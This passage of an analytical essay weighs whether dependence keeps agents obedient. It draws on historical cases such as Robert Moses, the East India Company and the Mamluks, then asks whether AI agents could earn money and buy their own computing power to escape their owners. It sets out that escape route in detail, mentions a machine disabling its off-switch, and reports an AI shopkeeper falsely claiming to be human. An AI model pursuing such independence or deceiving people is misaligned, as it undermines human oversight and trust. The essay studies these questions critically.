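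Kapp's failure is the clearest example of P1 among soldiers, because the rebels had weapons but lacked the legitimacy and cooperation they also needed. It is also a favourable case for P1, because Berlin had strong unions and a complicated economy, the conditions under which Finer expected coups to fail. He found that in much of the world, soldiers who seized power had little trouble finding civilians to help them. That fits his theory, but it also means that the need for legitimacy and cooperation restrains some armies far more than others.

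### The men who repaired the machines

Experts inside an organisation can gain surprising power if others can't do without them. Crozier's best-known example is the French state tobacco monopoly, which ran 14 factories from an office in Paris. *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) describes it in detail. A workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers and 60 to 120 production workers, four-fifths of whom were women. Supervisors were formally in charge of production, but rules from Paris fixed the output norms and assigned jobs by seniority, so supervisors had very little left to decide.

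Nobody could tell from the rules when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Production workers received full pay only if they reached 85 per cent of the norm, even when a breakdown caused the shortfall. Only maintenance workers were allowed to make repairs, although some supervisors could perhaps have made them equally well. To protect their position, the maintenance workers hid the machines' plans and taught one another their repair methods on the job. They also led the union.

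Crozier expected such thorough rules to produce a calm workplace, but his interviews found much resentment. Three-quarters of production workers said they got on with their own maintenance man, while fewer spoke well of maintenance men as a group. Kuty takes this difference as a sign that production workers found it hard to express their hostility. About half the maintenance workers were very harsh about the supervisors, and a third of the supervisors would not say whether the maintenance workers were competent.

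Crozier concluded that people gain power by controlling something uncertain that affects others, and gain more when everything else is predictable. This agrees with Emerson's account of dependence. When a production worker's machine stopped, only one man could repair it, so her pay depended on how quickly he chose to work, while he needed very little from her.

He could leave a machine idle, but he could not change the output norm, hire anyone or decide what the factory made. His power in the workshop depended on his monopoly on repairs, which came from regulations that his employer had made and could change. Paris could have ended the monopoly by letting supervisors repair machines, although the union would have fought this.

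Maintenance skill did not bring such power everywhere. Chatzis, in *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses*, a history of the three decades after 1945, quotes Rousset, who had helped found an association of heads of maintenance in the early 1930s. Rousset remembered the head of maintenance as a general dogsbody, at the beck and call of a manufacturing department that had priority over everything. His recollection is one man's grievance, but machines broke down in those factories too, which suggests that the tobacco workers owed their position to the monopoly's rules at least as much as to what they knew.

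Employers can also reduce an expert's hold over them by having his knowledge written down. Between the wars, French engineers proposed regular inspections, a logbook of damage and repairs for every machine, and written instructions from a planning unit. Maintenance engineers who met in 1949 and 1950 believed that well-organised American firms put about eight in ten maintenance staff on prevention, while even the most progressive French firms put about eight in ten on repairs. Preventing breakdowns removes chances to bargain, and a mechanic with the machine's logbook can take over from one who has left. Crozier had said more generally that experts keep their strong position only as long as nobody can reduce their own task to rules.

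People can gain power over their superiors without specialised knowledge. In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, David Mechanic (1962) argues that secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates do so by controlling access to people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment and other means of getting things done. A secretary who decides which callers get through to a director has power over the callers and some over the director. Effort and interest matter too, since a busy superior is often glad to leave a dull task to somebody else, who soon becomes the only person who understands it. People also gain power the longer they stay in an organisation, the more central their position and the harder they are to replace.

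*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) extended this reasoning from individuals to departments. It proposed that the division of labour itself distributes power, because it makes departments depend on one another. The evidence for this theory is mixed. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) tested it on the responses of 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

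All of these people could obstruct their superiors, but most kept taking direction. A director can't easily manage for a week without a good secretary, yet the secretary would lose her power over callers as soon as she left, because they call to reach the director.

### What they could get elsewhere

An agent's need for others restrains it only while it has no better alternative. For example, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) argue in *Actors and Systems* that Catholic bishops lost much of their authority over parish priests once priests could leave the Church without being punished. They think such traditional authority declines mainly because people have more choices, and that values may change afterwards. They give no figures for priests, and some may have left anyway because they lost their faith.

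The table below applies the same question to the people in this account. Its last column is a rough judgement. The table treats soldiers as a group, since a soldier who mutinies alone achieves nothing, and treats officials and experts individually. A government itself supplies very little of what soldiers need. Most of it comes from taxpayers, civil servants and the public, so ministers control an army largely through other people's willingness to side with the ministers.

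| Who | What they need | Who supplies it | How easily they could get it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Pay, fuel and weapons | Taxpayers and firms, through the government | Easily for a few months, by seizing stocks; after that they need a working economy, a foreign patron or businesses of their own |
| Soldiers who want to govern | Legitimacy | The public | With difficulty where people are attached to civil institutions, and more easily where they are not |
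| Soldiers who want to govern | Administrators and technicians | Civil servants and private firms | Easily if the existing staff will work for them; otherwise only in a simple economy |
| Officials | A budget | Parliament and the finance ministry | Hardly at all |
| Officials | Legal authority | The legislature | Nowhere, since a statute attaches it to the office |
| Officials | Political backing | The minister | Sometimes from another minister, or by waiting for the next one |
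| Tobacco maintenance workers | The sole right to make repairs | Regulations from Paris | Nowhere, though their union could defend it |
| Tobacco maintenance workers | Wages | The monopoly | Fairly easily, since other factories need mechanics, but their knowledge of these particular machines would be worth less there |
| Secretaries and hospital attendants | Access to people, information and equipment | Their employer | Only by starting again in another organisation |

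## Is it dependence that keeps agents obedient?

A tax inspector who needs her minister's backing might follow his instructions even if she didn't need it, so the more useful cases for P1 are agents who stopped needing something their principals had supplied.

### Robert Moses and the bridge tolls

Robert Moses ran for governor of New York in 1934 and lost badly, but *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) credits him with a greater effect on the physical character of New York City than anyone else. He was already able and popular in 1934, when Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia put him in charge of the city's parks and of new authorities to build bridges. Over the next four years he largely stopped needing the mayor's money.

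An authority of this kind sold bonds to pay for a bridge, charged tolls until it had repaid them, then closed and handed the bridge to the city. Robert Caro's 1974 account in *The New Yorker*, which *the power brokeriii* (2021) reprints, explains how Moses avoided this. The Henry Hudson Bridge needed 1.56 million cars a year, at ten cents each, to cover the payments on the bonds for its lower level. More than 10.3 million crossed in 1938. By then Moses could expect about $4.5 million a year from all his authorities, as much as his entire parks budget. Bankers would lend roughly $18 for each dollar of yearly tolls, so this could support $81 million of bonds. If he spent some of that on more bridges, they would bring in more tolls and support more borrowing.

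The law required Moses to use any surplus to repay the bonds early. But he drafted his own bills, and in 1937 he added a sentence that allowed the Triborough Bridge Authority to replace old bonds with new ones and to spend money on "any other corporate purpose". The authority would still close once it had repaid its bonds, but now it never had to finish repaying them. He also had the authority's powers written into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so the city and state could no longer take those powers back unless Moses and the bondholders agreed. The state also promised holders of bonds issued after 1 January 1940 that several of the authority's bridges would face no competing road crossing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*.

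In 1938, during a quarrel with Moses over hiring, Mayor LaGuardia told him that bondholders had no say in how the city ran its affairs. "I think you had better read the agreements and contracts," Moses replied. LaGuardia read them, asked his lawyers and dropped the subject. According to Caro, Moses treated LaGuardia as an equal from then on.

As Moses became more independent of the city, the city came to need him more, because it had little money and few engineers of its own. LaGuardia could still dismiss him as parks commissioner, but Moses might then have stopped seeking state money for railway crossings that the city could not afford to rebuild. Because the mayor lost most of his hold over Moses at about the same time as Moses gained one over him, we can't tell from this case how much each change mattered. Later mayors had no more success in controlling him. *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974)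 describes Moses pushing an appointment form across Mayor Robert Wagner's desk on inauguration day. Wagner signed it because he could not risk letting Moses resign.

Moses still needed other people. He gave political leaders about a million dollars a year in legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations retainers, and by Caro's account the recipients defended him. Ballon and Jackson think Caro overstated Moses's power. His projects needed federal money and followed federal priorities. He often trimmed them to satisfy objectors, and he lost a fight over a road through Washington Square Park.

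Moses lost Triborough in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged it into a regional transport agency. Railway Age's *William J. Ronan, 1913-2014* credits Rockefeller's aide William Ronan with outmanoeuvring him. *Power and Democracy in Urban Planning* (Friedman, 2015) reports that Caro believed the bondholders could have stopped the merger in court. But the trustee for the bonds was Chase, a bank run by the governor's brother, and the threatened lawsuit came to nothing. Moses had used a contract with investors to free himself from voters, so he lost his position when the investors' trustee would not enforce that contract.

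### A trading company with an army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600. For a century and a half it shipped silver from London to pay for Indian cloth, since Indians wanted few English goods. In 1765, after the Company won two decisive battles, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company could now use Indian taxes to buy Indian goods and pay soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 of them.

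The Company's directors in London soon had trouble controlling their governors. They wanted dividends and repeatedly forbade new conquests, which were expensive. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India anyway. London eventually recalled him but kept most of the territory. The new tax revenue let a governor in Calcutta start a war without first asking London to pay for it. Distance was also part of the problem, since a letter took about six months to arrive, but letters had been just as slow before the Company gained this revenue in 1765.

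Parliament's control over the Company grew stronger. By 1772 a famine in Bengal, military spending and a banking crisis in London had left the Company unable to pay its debts. It asked the government for help and got a loan of £1.4 million and a law that gave ministers a say in how it governed Bengal. Parliament took away the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. After a huge rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown, and the Company gave them up without a fight.

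The Company gave them up because tax revenue had replaced only one of the things it needed from Britain. It still needed a charter, British officers, London lenders and a navy to keep the sea routes open. Its directors and shareholders also lived in England, within reach of the courts. The timing in 1773 supports P1, because Parliament gained control when the Company needed money again. But Parliament also had more reason to want control of a company that had become rich and was governing millions of people.

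### The soldiers who killed their sultan

The Mamluks were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, trained and usually freed. In thirteenth-century Egypt, most came from Turkic peoples on the steppe north of the Black Sea. Rulers liked them partly because they were dependent. A Mamluk arrived with no family or land in Egypt and owed his pay, rank and education to his master. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built an elite regiment of perhaps a thousand of them and housed it on an island in the Nile.

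Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was marching on Cairo. His Mamluk regiment helped to defeat the crusaders the following February. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave the best posts to his own followers and threatened his father's men. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluk commanders ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The Mamluks needed money from Egypt's farmland as much as before, but they no longer needed a member of the old dynasty to hand it out. The clerks and tax collectors kept working for whoever held Cairo. Kapp's coup in Berlin failed because officials there refused to work for him.

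The Mamluks were much less sure of their right to rule. They first put al-Salih's widow on the throne, then paired one of their own commanders with a child from the old dynasty. In 1261 Sultan Baybars installed a caliph in Cairo, who formally granted him authority. They also needed traders to bring new boys from the steppe, because their own sons generally could not join the elite regiments. And they had to fear one another, since rival commanders murdered or deposed many of the later sultans.

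Loyalty could explain these events just as well as need does. The regiment may have been devoted to al-Salih and felt nothing for a son it barely knew. Either way, the Mamluks' dependence on one man did not give his heir control over them.

### Agents who did not need the money and obeyed anyway

Moses and the Mamluks are a biased sample, because historians remember them for escaping control. Independent agents who kept obeying get less attention. In 1998 China's leaders told the army to give up its thousands of businesses, and it largely complied, although it received a bigger budget in return. Until 1871 most British infantry and cavalry officers bought their commissions, and many lived mainly on family money. Ministers had little hold over them through their pay, yet the army stayed obedient. Defenders of the system said that men with estates had too much to lose from a revolution. If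 so, the officers still depended on the existing order.

In 1914, British cavalry officers still relied on private incomes. The government wanted troops ready to enforce Irish home rule against resistance in Ulster. The officers' commander offered them a chance to resign, and General Hubert Gough and most of the others took it. But Finer recounts that Gough later told the War Office he would have taken his brigade to Belfast if directly ordered to. Their private incomes may have made it easier for these officers to resign, but they didn't try to take over.

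### Rulers who live on oil

A government in principle serves its citizens, and one hold they have over it is that it needs their taxes. A government with enough oil can do without them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such governments are less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He used oil exports as a share of each country's economy to predict its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, controlling for income, the share of Muslims in the population and how democratic the country already was.

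Oil exporters scored lower on democracy, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. So did exporters of other minerals, but not exporters of farm products. Kuwait's fuel exports equalled 46 per cent of its economy in 1995, and a state that reliant on oil would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. That is noticeable, but it would not by itself turn a secure democracy into a dictatorship. Norway remained thoroughly democratic with fuel exports equal to 13 per cent of its economy.

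Only some of those 1.5 points can count towards P1, because Ross found at least tentative support for several ways in which oil might protect a ruler. Low taxes may leave people with less reason to demand a say, which is close to what P1 predicts. But a ruler can also spend oil money on favours for possible opponents or on police, which makes him stronger without reducing his need for others. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education, that tend to favour democracy.

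He also cites studies of single countries where rulers' need for money changed. Jill Crystal found that after the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants. In Jordan, according to Laurie Brand, demands for representation grew after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury, however, saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had led to revolts.

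Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states might be undemocratic for reasons that predate oil production, such as weak institutions. To account for this, they followed the same 168 countries over time, with data from as early as 1800 up to 2006. They also compared oil producers with similar countries that had little oil. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became more democratic.

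Both results could be right for different periods. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only in some places or only after the oil price rises of the 1970s. They point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. In 2014, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil made a move to democracy less likely from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so many rulers of oil states still needed other income. That explanation fits P1, but it deserves less weight than a prediction would, because it came after data covering a longer period had failed to show an effect.

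### An unpaid army stands down

P1 is harder to reconcile with an army that obeyed a principal who had failed to pay it. In March 1783 the Continental Army was waiting at Newburgh, New York, for the treaty that would end the American war of independence. Congress couldn't levy taxes and had paid the soldiers only irregularly. It had also promised the officers a pension of half-pay for life but had done nothing to provide it.

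According to *Collections*, an essay on the American military's relations with civilians, some politicians who wanted a stronger central government then encouraged the officers to pressure Congress. On 10 March two anonymous letters circulated in the camp. One called an unauthorised meeting, and the other threatened that the army would refuse to disband. General George Washington objected to the meeting and called an official one for 15 March. His request for a report on it suggested that he would not attend.

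Washington came anyway and urged the officers to reject anyone who tried to "open the flood-gates of civil discord". Then he took out a letter from Congress, fumbled with it and put on glasses that the officers had not known he wore. He told them that he had grown grey in their service and was now almost blind. After he left, the officers passed a resolution declaring their confidence in Congress. Historians don't know whether any of them had seriously planned a coup.

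For a few days these officers became harder to control, as we would expect if soldiers obey in return for pay. But they backed down before Congress had given them anything.

P1 fits this case better if it covers everything the officers needed. They could have seized Congress, but its treasury was nearly empty and the states that could levy taxes did not want to pay mutineers. Their claims to back pay were worthless unless a recognised government survived to honour them. One of the letters had suggested that the army withdraw to unsettled country if the war went on. Washington pointed out that the officers would have to leave behind their wives, children and farms.

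These needs made a coup a poor choice, but they were the same before and after Washington spoke, so they can't explain why his speech had such an effect. A defender of P1 could add more needs until the theory fits, but almost everyone needs something, so any obedient army could be explained this way.

### Professional officers

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism keeps armies out of politics. He defined professional officers as having a special skill, a sense of responsibility to the state and loyalty to their profession. He thought officers who spend their careers mastering war will leave politics to politicians and serve whichever civilians lawfully hold power.

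Finer replied that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional and notorious for intervening in politics. Calling them less than fully professional for that reason would make obedience part of the definition of professionalism, and no case could then disprove the theory. *Collections* makes the same objection to Huntington's argument. It adds that people in other professions often band together to pursue their own interests, and that military training is unlikely to stop officers from doing the same.

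Finer thought that professionalism could even cause disobedience. Officers may come to believe that they serve the nation rather than the politicians in power, or that only they are competent to decide the army's size and equipment. They also dislike policing their own people, which helped cause the Turkish coup of 1960.

Huntington's theory predicts little about Newburgh, because he dated professional officer corps to the nineteenth century. Finer's theory predicts that the officers would stand down if they believed in civilian supremacy, and it explains why Washington appealed to that belief. But in June 1783, when Washington was not there to dissuade them, several hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting, and Congress fled to New Jersey. Any belief in civilian supremacy in the army was too weak to restrain every unit without his help.

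Norms may also rest partly on need. *Collections* describes American civilian control as a bargain in which officers stay out of domestic politics, politicians avoid involving them in it, and the public gives the armed forces unusual trust. Officers value that trust and could lose it. They may keep to the bargain because they believe in it, because they want to keep the public's respect, or for both reasons.

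### Fear, and not knowing who else will join

The danger a soldier faces in a mutiny depends on how many others join. If he mutinies alone, he faces a court martial, but if the whole army mutinies, there may be nobody left to hold one. Suppose each of 100 officers will rebel if he expects at least 50 of the others to, but not otherwise. If they all expect 80 to join, they all rebel. If they all expect 10, nobody does, even though their grievances are the same in both cases.

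The officers' beliefs about one another explain the sudden collapse of the Newburgh scheme better than need does. The anonymous letters had let each officer imagine that most of the others were ready to act. When Washington walked in, every officer learned that the commander opposed the scheme and saw that the others had learned it too. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, Naunihal Singh similarly argues that soldiers in a coup mostly join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another.

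Finer quotes the German army chief Hans von Seeckt, who warned in 1923 that a civil war would end in mutual destruction, as in the Thirty Years' War. An army that loses a civil war can also be abolished. After José Figueres led a successful revolt in Costa Rica in 1948, he dissolved the army and replaced it with a police force of 1,000.

Punishment can still deter soldiers who need nothing, but the difficulty of organising a revolt protects a principal only from agents who have to organise one. Moses had to persuade very few people in order to keep the tolls, because the law had given the powers of his authorities to him or to small boards that deferred to him.

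### People who do not want to rule

LeCun's explanation, that most people don't want to dominate others, fits Newburgh well. The officers wanted their pay and pensions, and few seem to have wanted to govern. Washington could probably have made himself very powerful, but he resigned his command that December and went home to his farm.

Moses and the East India Company fit it less well. Caro thinks Moses at first wanted power only to build parks and roads, and began to want it for its own sake much later. Yet in the 1930s, when he was still mainly trying to get things built, Moses wrote the clauses that put him beyond the mayor's control. The Company's directors said for decades that they wanted trade and not territory, but they ended up governing much of India.

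Even without a drive to dominate, these people had reason to escape control, because it got in the way of their other aims. Russell's coffee-fetching machine would disable its off-switch for the same reason. Lacking that drive restrains agents who want little that their principal would forbid, which is true of most officials on most days, but it does much less to restrain someone with a plan to rebuild a city.

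### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, offers an example in which need plays almost no part. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested engineers try to build something like a mother's instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even after it became much more intelligent than they are.

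A mother's care for her baby is good evidence that the strong sometimes serve the weak without needing them. The baby supplies nothing she needs to live, and it can't dismiss her or punish her, except by crying. She still gets up at night to feed it, often when she would much rather sleep. If all obedience worked this way, P1 would be false.

A baby gets a lot of care but has little control. It can get its mother to come but not to hand over the scissors, and she decides when it goes to bed and which doctor it sees. It can direct her only where she already wants to help. If AI looked after people this way, they might be safe and happy without being in charge.

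Evolution favoured mothers' care because children carry their mothers' genes, and a machine would have to acquire such care some other way. Even among humans, it sometimes fails. In nineteenth-century Europe, many thousands of poor or unmarried mothers left their newborns at foundling hospitals, where a large share of the babies died.

The officers' affection for Washington is probably one reason why putting on his glasses at Newburgh helped win them over. But they felt much less for Congress, the principal they were supposed to obey. If Washington had sided with the conspirators, the same affection would have helped the conspiracy.

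### How much obedience rests on need

Suppose that 100 agents are strong enough to defy their principals and 90 of them obey. If they all stopped needing their principals tomorrow, a reasonable guess is that 45 to 60 of the 90 would still be obeying in twenty years, which means that need accounts for roughly a third to a half of their obedience. The cases of the Chinese generals and the British officers with private incomes suggest that many would keep obeying, while those of Moses, the Company's governors and the Mamluks suggest that quite a few would not. The oil studies suggest a modest effect that may appear only in some periods. The range is rough because it comes from a handful of famous cases and disputed statistics.

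The average also hides a lot of variation. An agent's need for its principal makes no difference when the agent agrees with its orders. It matters most when the agent badly wants something its principal forbids, as Moses did, and many of the hundred agents would never want anything like that. Other restraints may also weaken once the need has gone. Crozier and Friedberg thought that priests gained more choices first and changed their values later. If that order is usual, an agent that has just become independent will seem more reliable than it will turn out to be.

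If dependence accounts for a third to a half of human obedience, P1 is true, but the human cases are still some evidence about AI. The remaining half to two-thirds would rest on belief in civilian rule, fear, the difficulty of organising a revolt, modest ambitions and affection. An AI that needed nobody would be as obedient as the 45 to 60 agents who obey for these other reasons only if its restraints were about as strong as theirs.

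## Can AI act, earn and buy what it needs without human help?

Robert Moses escaped the mayor's control once he had tolls of his own to borrow against. To escape its owners in a similar way, an AI agent would have to finish work without help, get paid for it and spend the money on the computing it runs on. The industry uses "AI agent" to mean a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. An agent could earn money and buy computing while people still ran the power stations and chip factories.

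### How much agents finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

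Equal multiples on this scale represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Models are still improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as code, but they did worse on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

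OpenAI's agents complete less work unaided than benchmarks would suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's estimates of how often its agents finish its researchers' assignments without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the figure rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) but badly at writing the software that serves models to users (25 per cent). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He is right that agents can do less than benchmarks suggest, but OpenAI's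 figures for both task lengths at least doubled in seven months.

Agents can occasionally complete far larger projects. An Anthropic engineer asked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which worked around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). The agents could find many of their mistakes themselves because they could test whether the system booted.

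An agent's ability to tell when it has failed matters more than its success rate. Suppose a business needs ten jobs done in a row and an agent gets each right 46 per cent of the time. If it can tell when it has failed and each new attempt has the same chance, it needs about 22 attempts on average. If it can't tell, it has about one chance in 2,400 of getting all ten right. Agents at OpenAI still need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. People now do a good deal of checking for agents, and an agent without owners would have to check its own work or pay someone to do it.

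Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found the same weakness when he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He recounts in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. It then asked for permission to start requesting public records, and Mollick stopped it because he worried it would charge customers for a poor product. He thought the plan matched a strong one from his MBA students, and the model estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. In other projects, he found faults of taste that the model had not noticed but could fix in minutes.

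### Freelance work

An agent that can do a job may not do it well enough for anyone to pay for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with real commissions. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added a few projects from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, although half cost $200 or less.

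An agent gets the brief and the files and produces the work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36 per cent. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, logos, reports and simple interactive charts.

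Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model a rate of 41.3 per cent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 17.9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent. The newest model would therefore still disappoint clients on most typical freelance projects, but a year earlier AI models would have disappointed them on almost all.

The rate probably overstates what an agent could earn. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, because it succeeded mostly at cheaper jobs. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team, physical labour or waiting to see results. A freelancer has to find clients, agree a price and deal with complaints, so an agent with a high score can do the work but may not be able to run a freelance business.

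### Shops with an AI in charge

Trials in which an AI runs a shop do test these other skills. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

The second phase used newer models, better tools and a checklist for pricing, and by late 2025 the shop rarely made a weekly loss. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. The profits are weak evidence that an AI could survive in business, because people delivered and stacked the goods and rescued the agents from bad deals, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law. The customers were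 Anthropic employees, who had begun to tire of tricking the shopkeeper. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away its whole stock, after which it went bankrupt.

Anthropic's partner in the project, a start-up called Andon Labs, has since tried ordinary shops. In April 2026 it gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a store in San Francisco. Luna picks the stock, sets prices and directs three human employees. After five months just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the store as "down $62,000" after four months. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless $62,000 was the balance rather than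 the loss. Either way, the rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months, which is more than the store's sales, so it would have lost money even if the stock, staff and AI had been free.

Some of Luna's decisions made this worse. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the book normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store. Its employees had to remind it of things it had lost track of.

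Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. In about a month it spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs later switched it from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the wasteful orders. But in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

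These failures are only limited evidence about AI in general. Many human shopkeepers also fail in their first year, Andon Labs does not need to make a profit, and retail makes little use of what models do best. The trials also used models weaker than the best now available. But they do show how small errors of memory and judgement can add up when nobody corrects them for months.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Luna's kindness to its staff may therefore reduce its income. If agents ever had to earn money to keep running, the ones that lasted might be less considerate than Luna.

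### What an hour of work costs

An agent supports itself if it earns more than it costs to run. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. A token is a unit of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Text that the model has recently read costs only $0.20 per million tokens to read again, which makes an agent cheaper to run because it rereads its notes at every step.

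Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in an hour and rereads 100,000 tokens at each step, which comes to 20 million tokens, or $4. If it also reads 250,000 new tokens for $2 and writes 100,000 for $4, the hour costs $10. That seems about the right size, since Luna's bill of $20,000 for five months of running day and night works out to roughly $5.50 an hour.

The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid the professional about $22 an hour. An agent that was paid only for acceptable work, and succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time, would earn an average of $261 per attempt. If it cost $10 an hour to run and spent 28.9 hours on each project, as the professionals did, it would lose $28 per attempt. If it finished in a third of the time, it would make a profit of $165. The table shows how long it could work on each attempt before losing money, at running costs of $10 and $100 an hour.

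| Type of project | Fee | Average income per attempt | Break-even time at $10 an hour | Break-even time at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average project | $633 | $261 | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Average project, if the agent succeeds mainly at cheaper jobs, as Manus did | about $316 | $131 | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Median project | $200 | $83 | 8 hours | 50 minutes |

The higher cost is realistic for some work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. If 1,000 agents had all run for eight days to build that operating system, at $10 an hour each, they would have cost nearly $2 million.

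Costs per task can also vary a great deal between models with the same price per token, because some use fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI has priced its successor 20 per cent lower, matching Fable 5.2. Yet on one test of professional work, OpenAI put the successor's cost per task at about 5 per cent of Fable's (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*).

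An agent that worked quickly and chose its jobs well could probably cover its running costs from freelance work today, if someone else handled the clients. The margin has grown fast. With Fable 5.1's success rate, the average attempt would have brought in $113 instead of $261, and the tokens would have cost a quarter more.

This calculation assumes that clients will keep paying human prices, but they have little reason to do so once anyone can get the same work from an AI for $50. An agent working for itself would compete with many copies of the same model working for people, which would push its fee down towards the cost of computing. It might cover that cost indefinitely without ever saving anything. To build the kind of surplus that freed Moses from the mayor, it would need something its competitors lacked, such as a better model or loyal customers.

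### Who gets the money

All the money in these trials belongs to people. If Luna's store ever makes a profit, Andon Labs can spend it on something else, and a freelance agent's fees would go to whoever owned its account. An agent that earned a million dollars for its owner would be just as dependent on the owner, who would, if anything, have a stronger reason to keep control of it.

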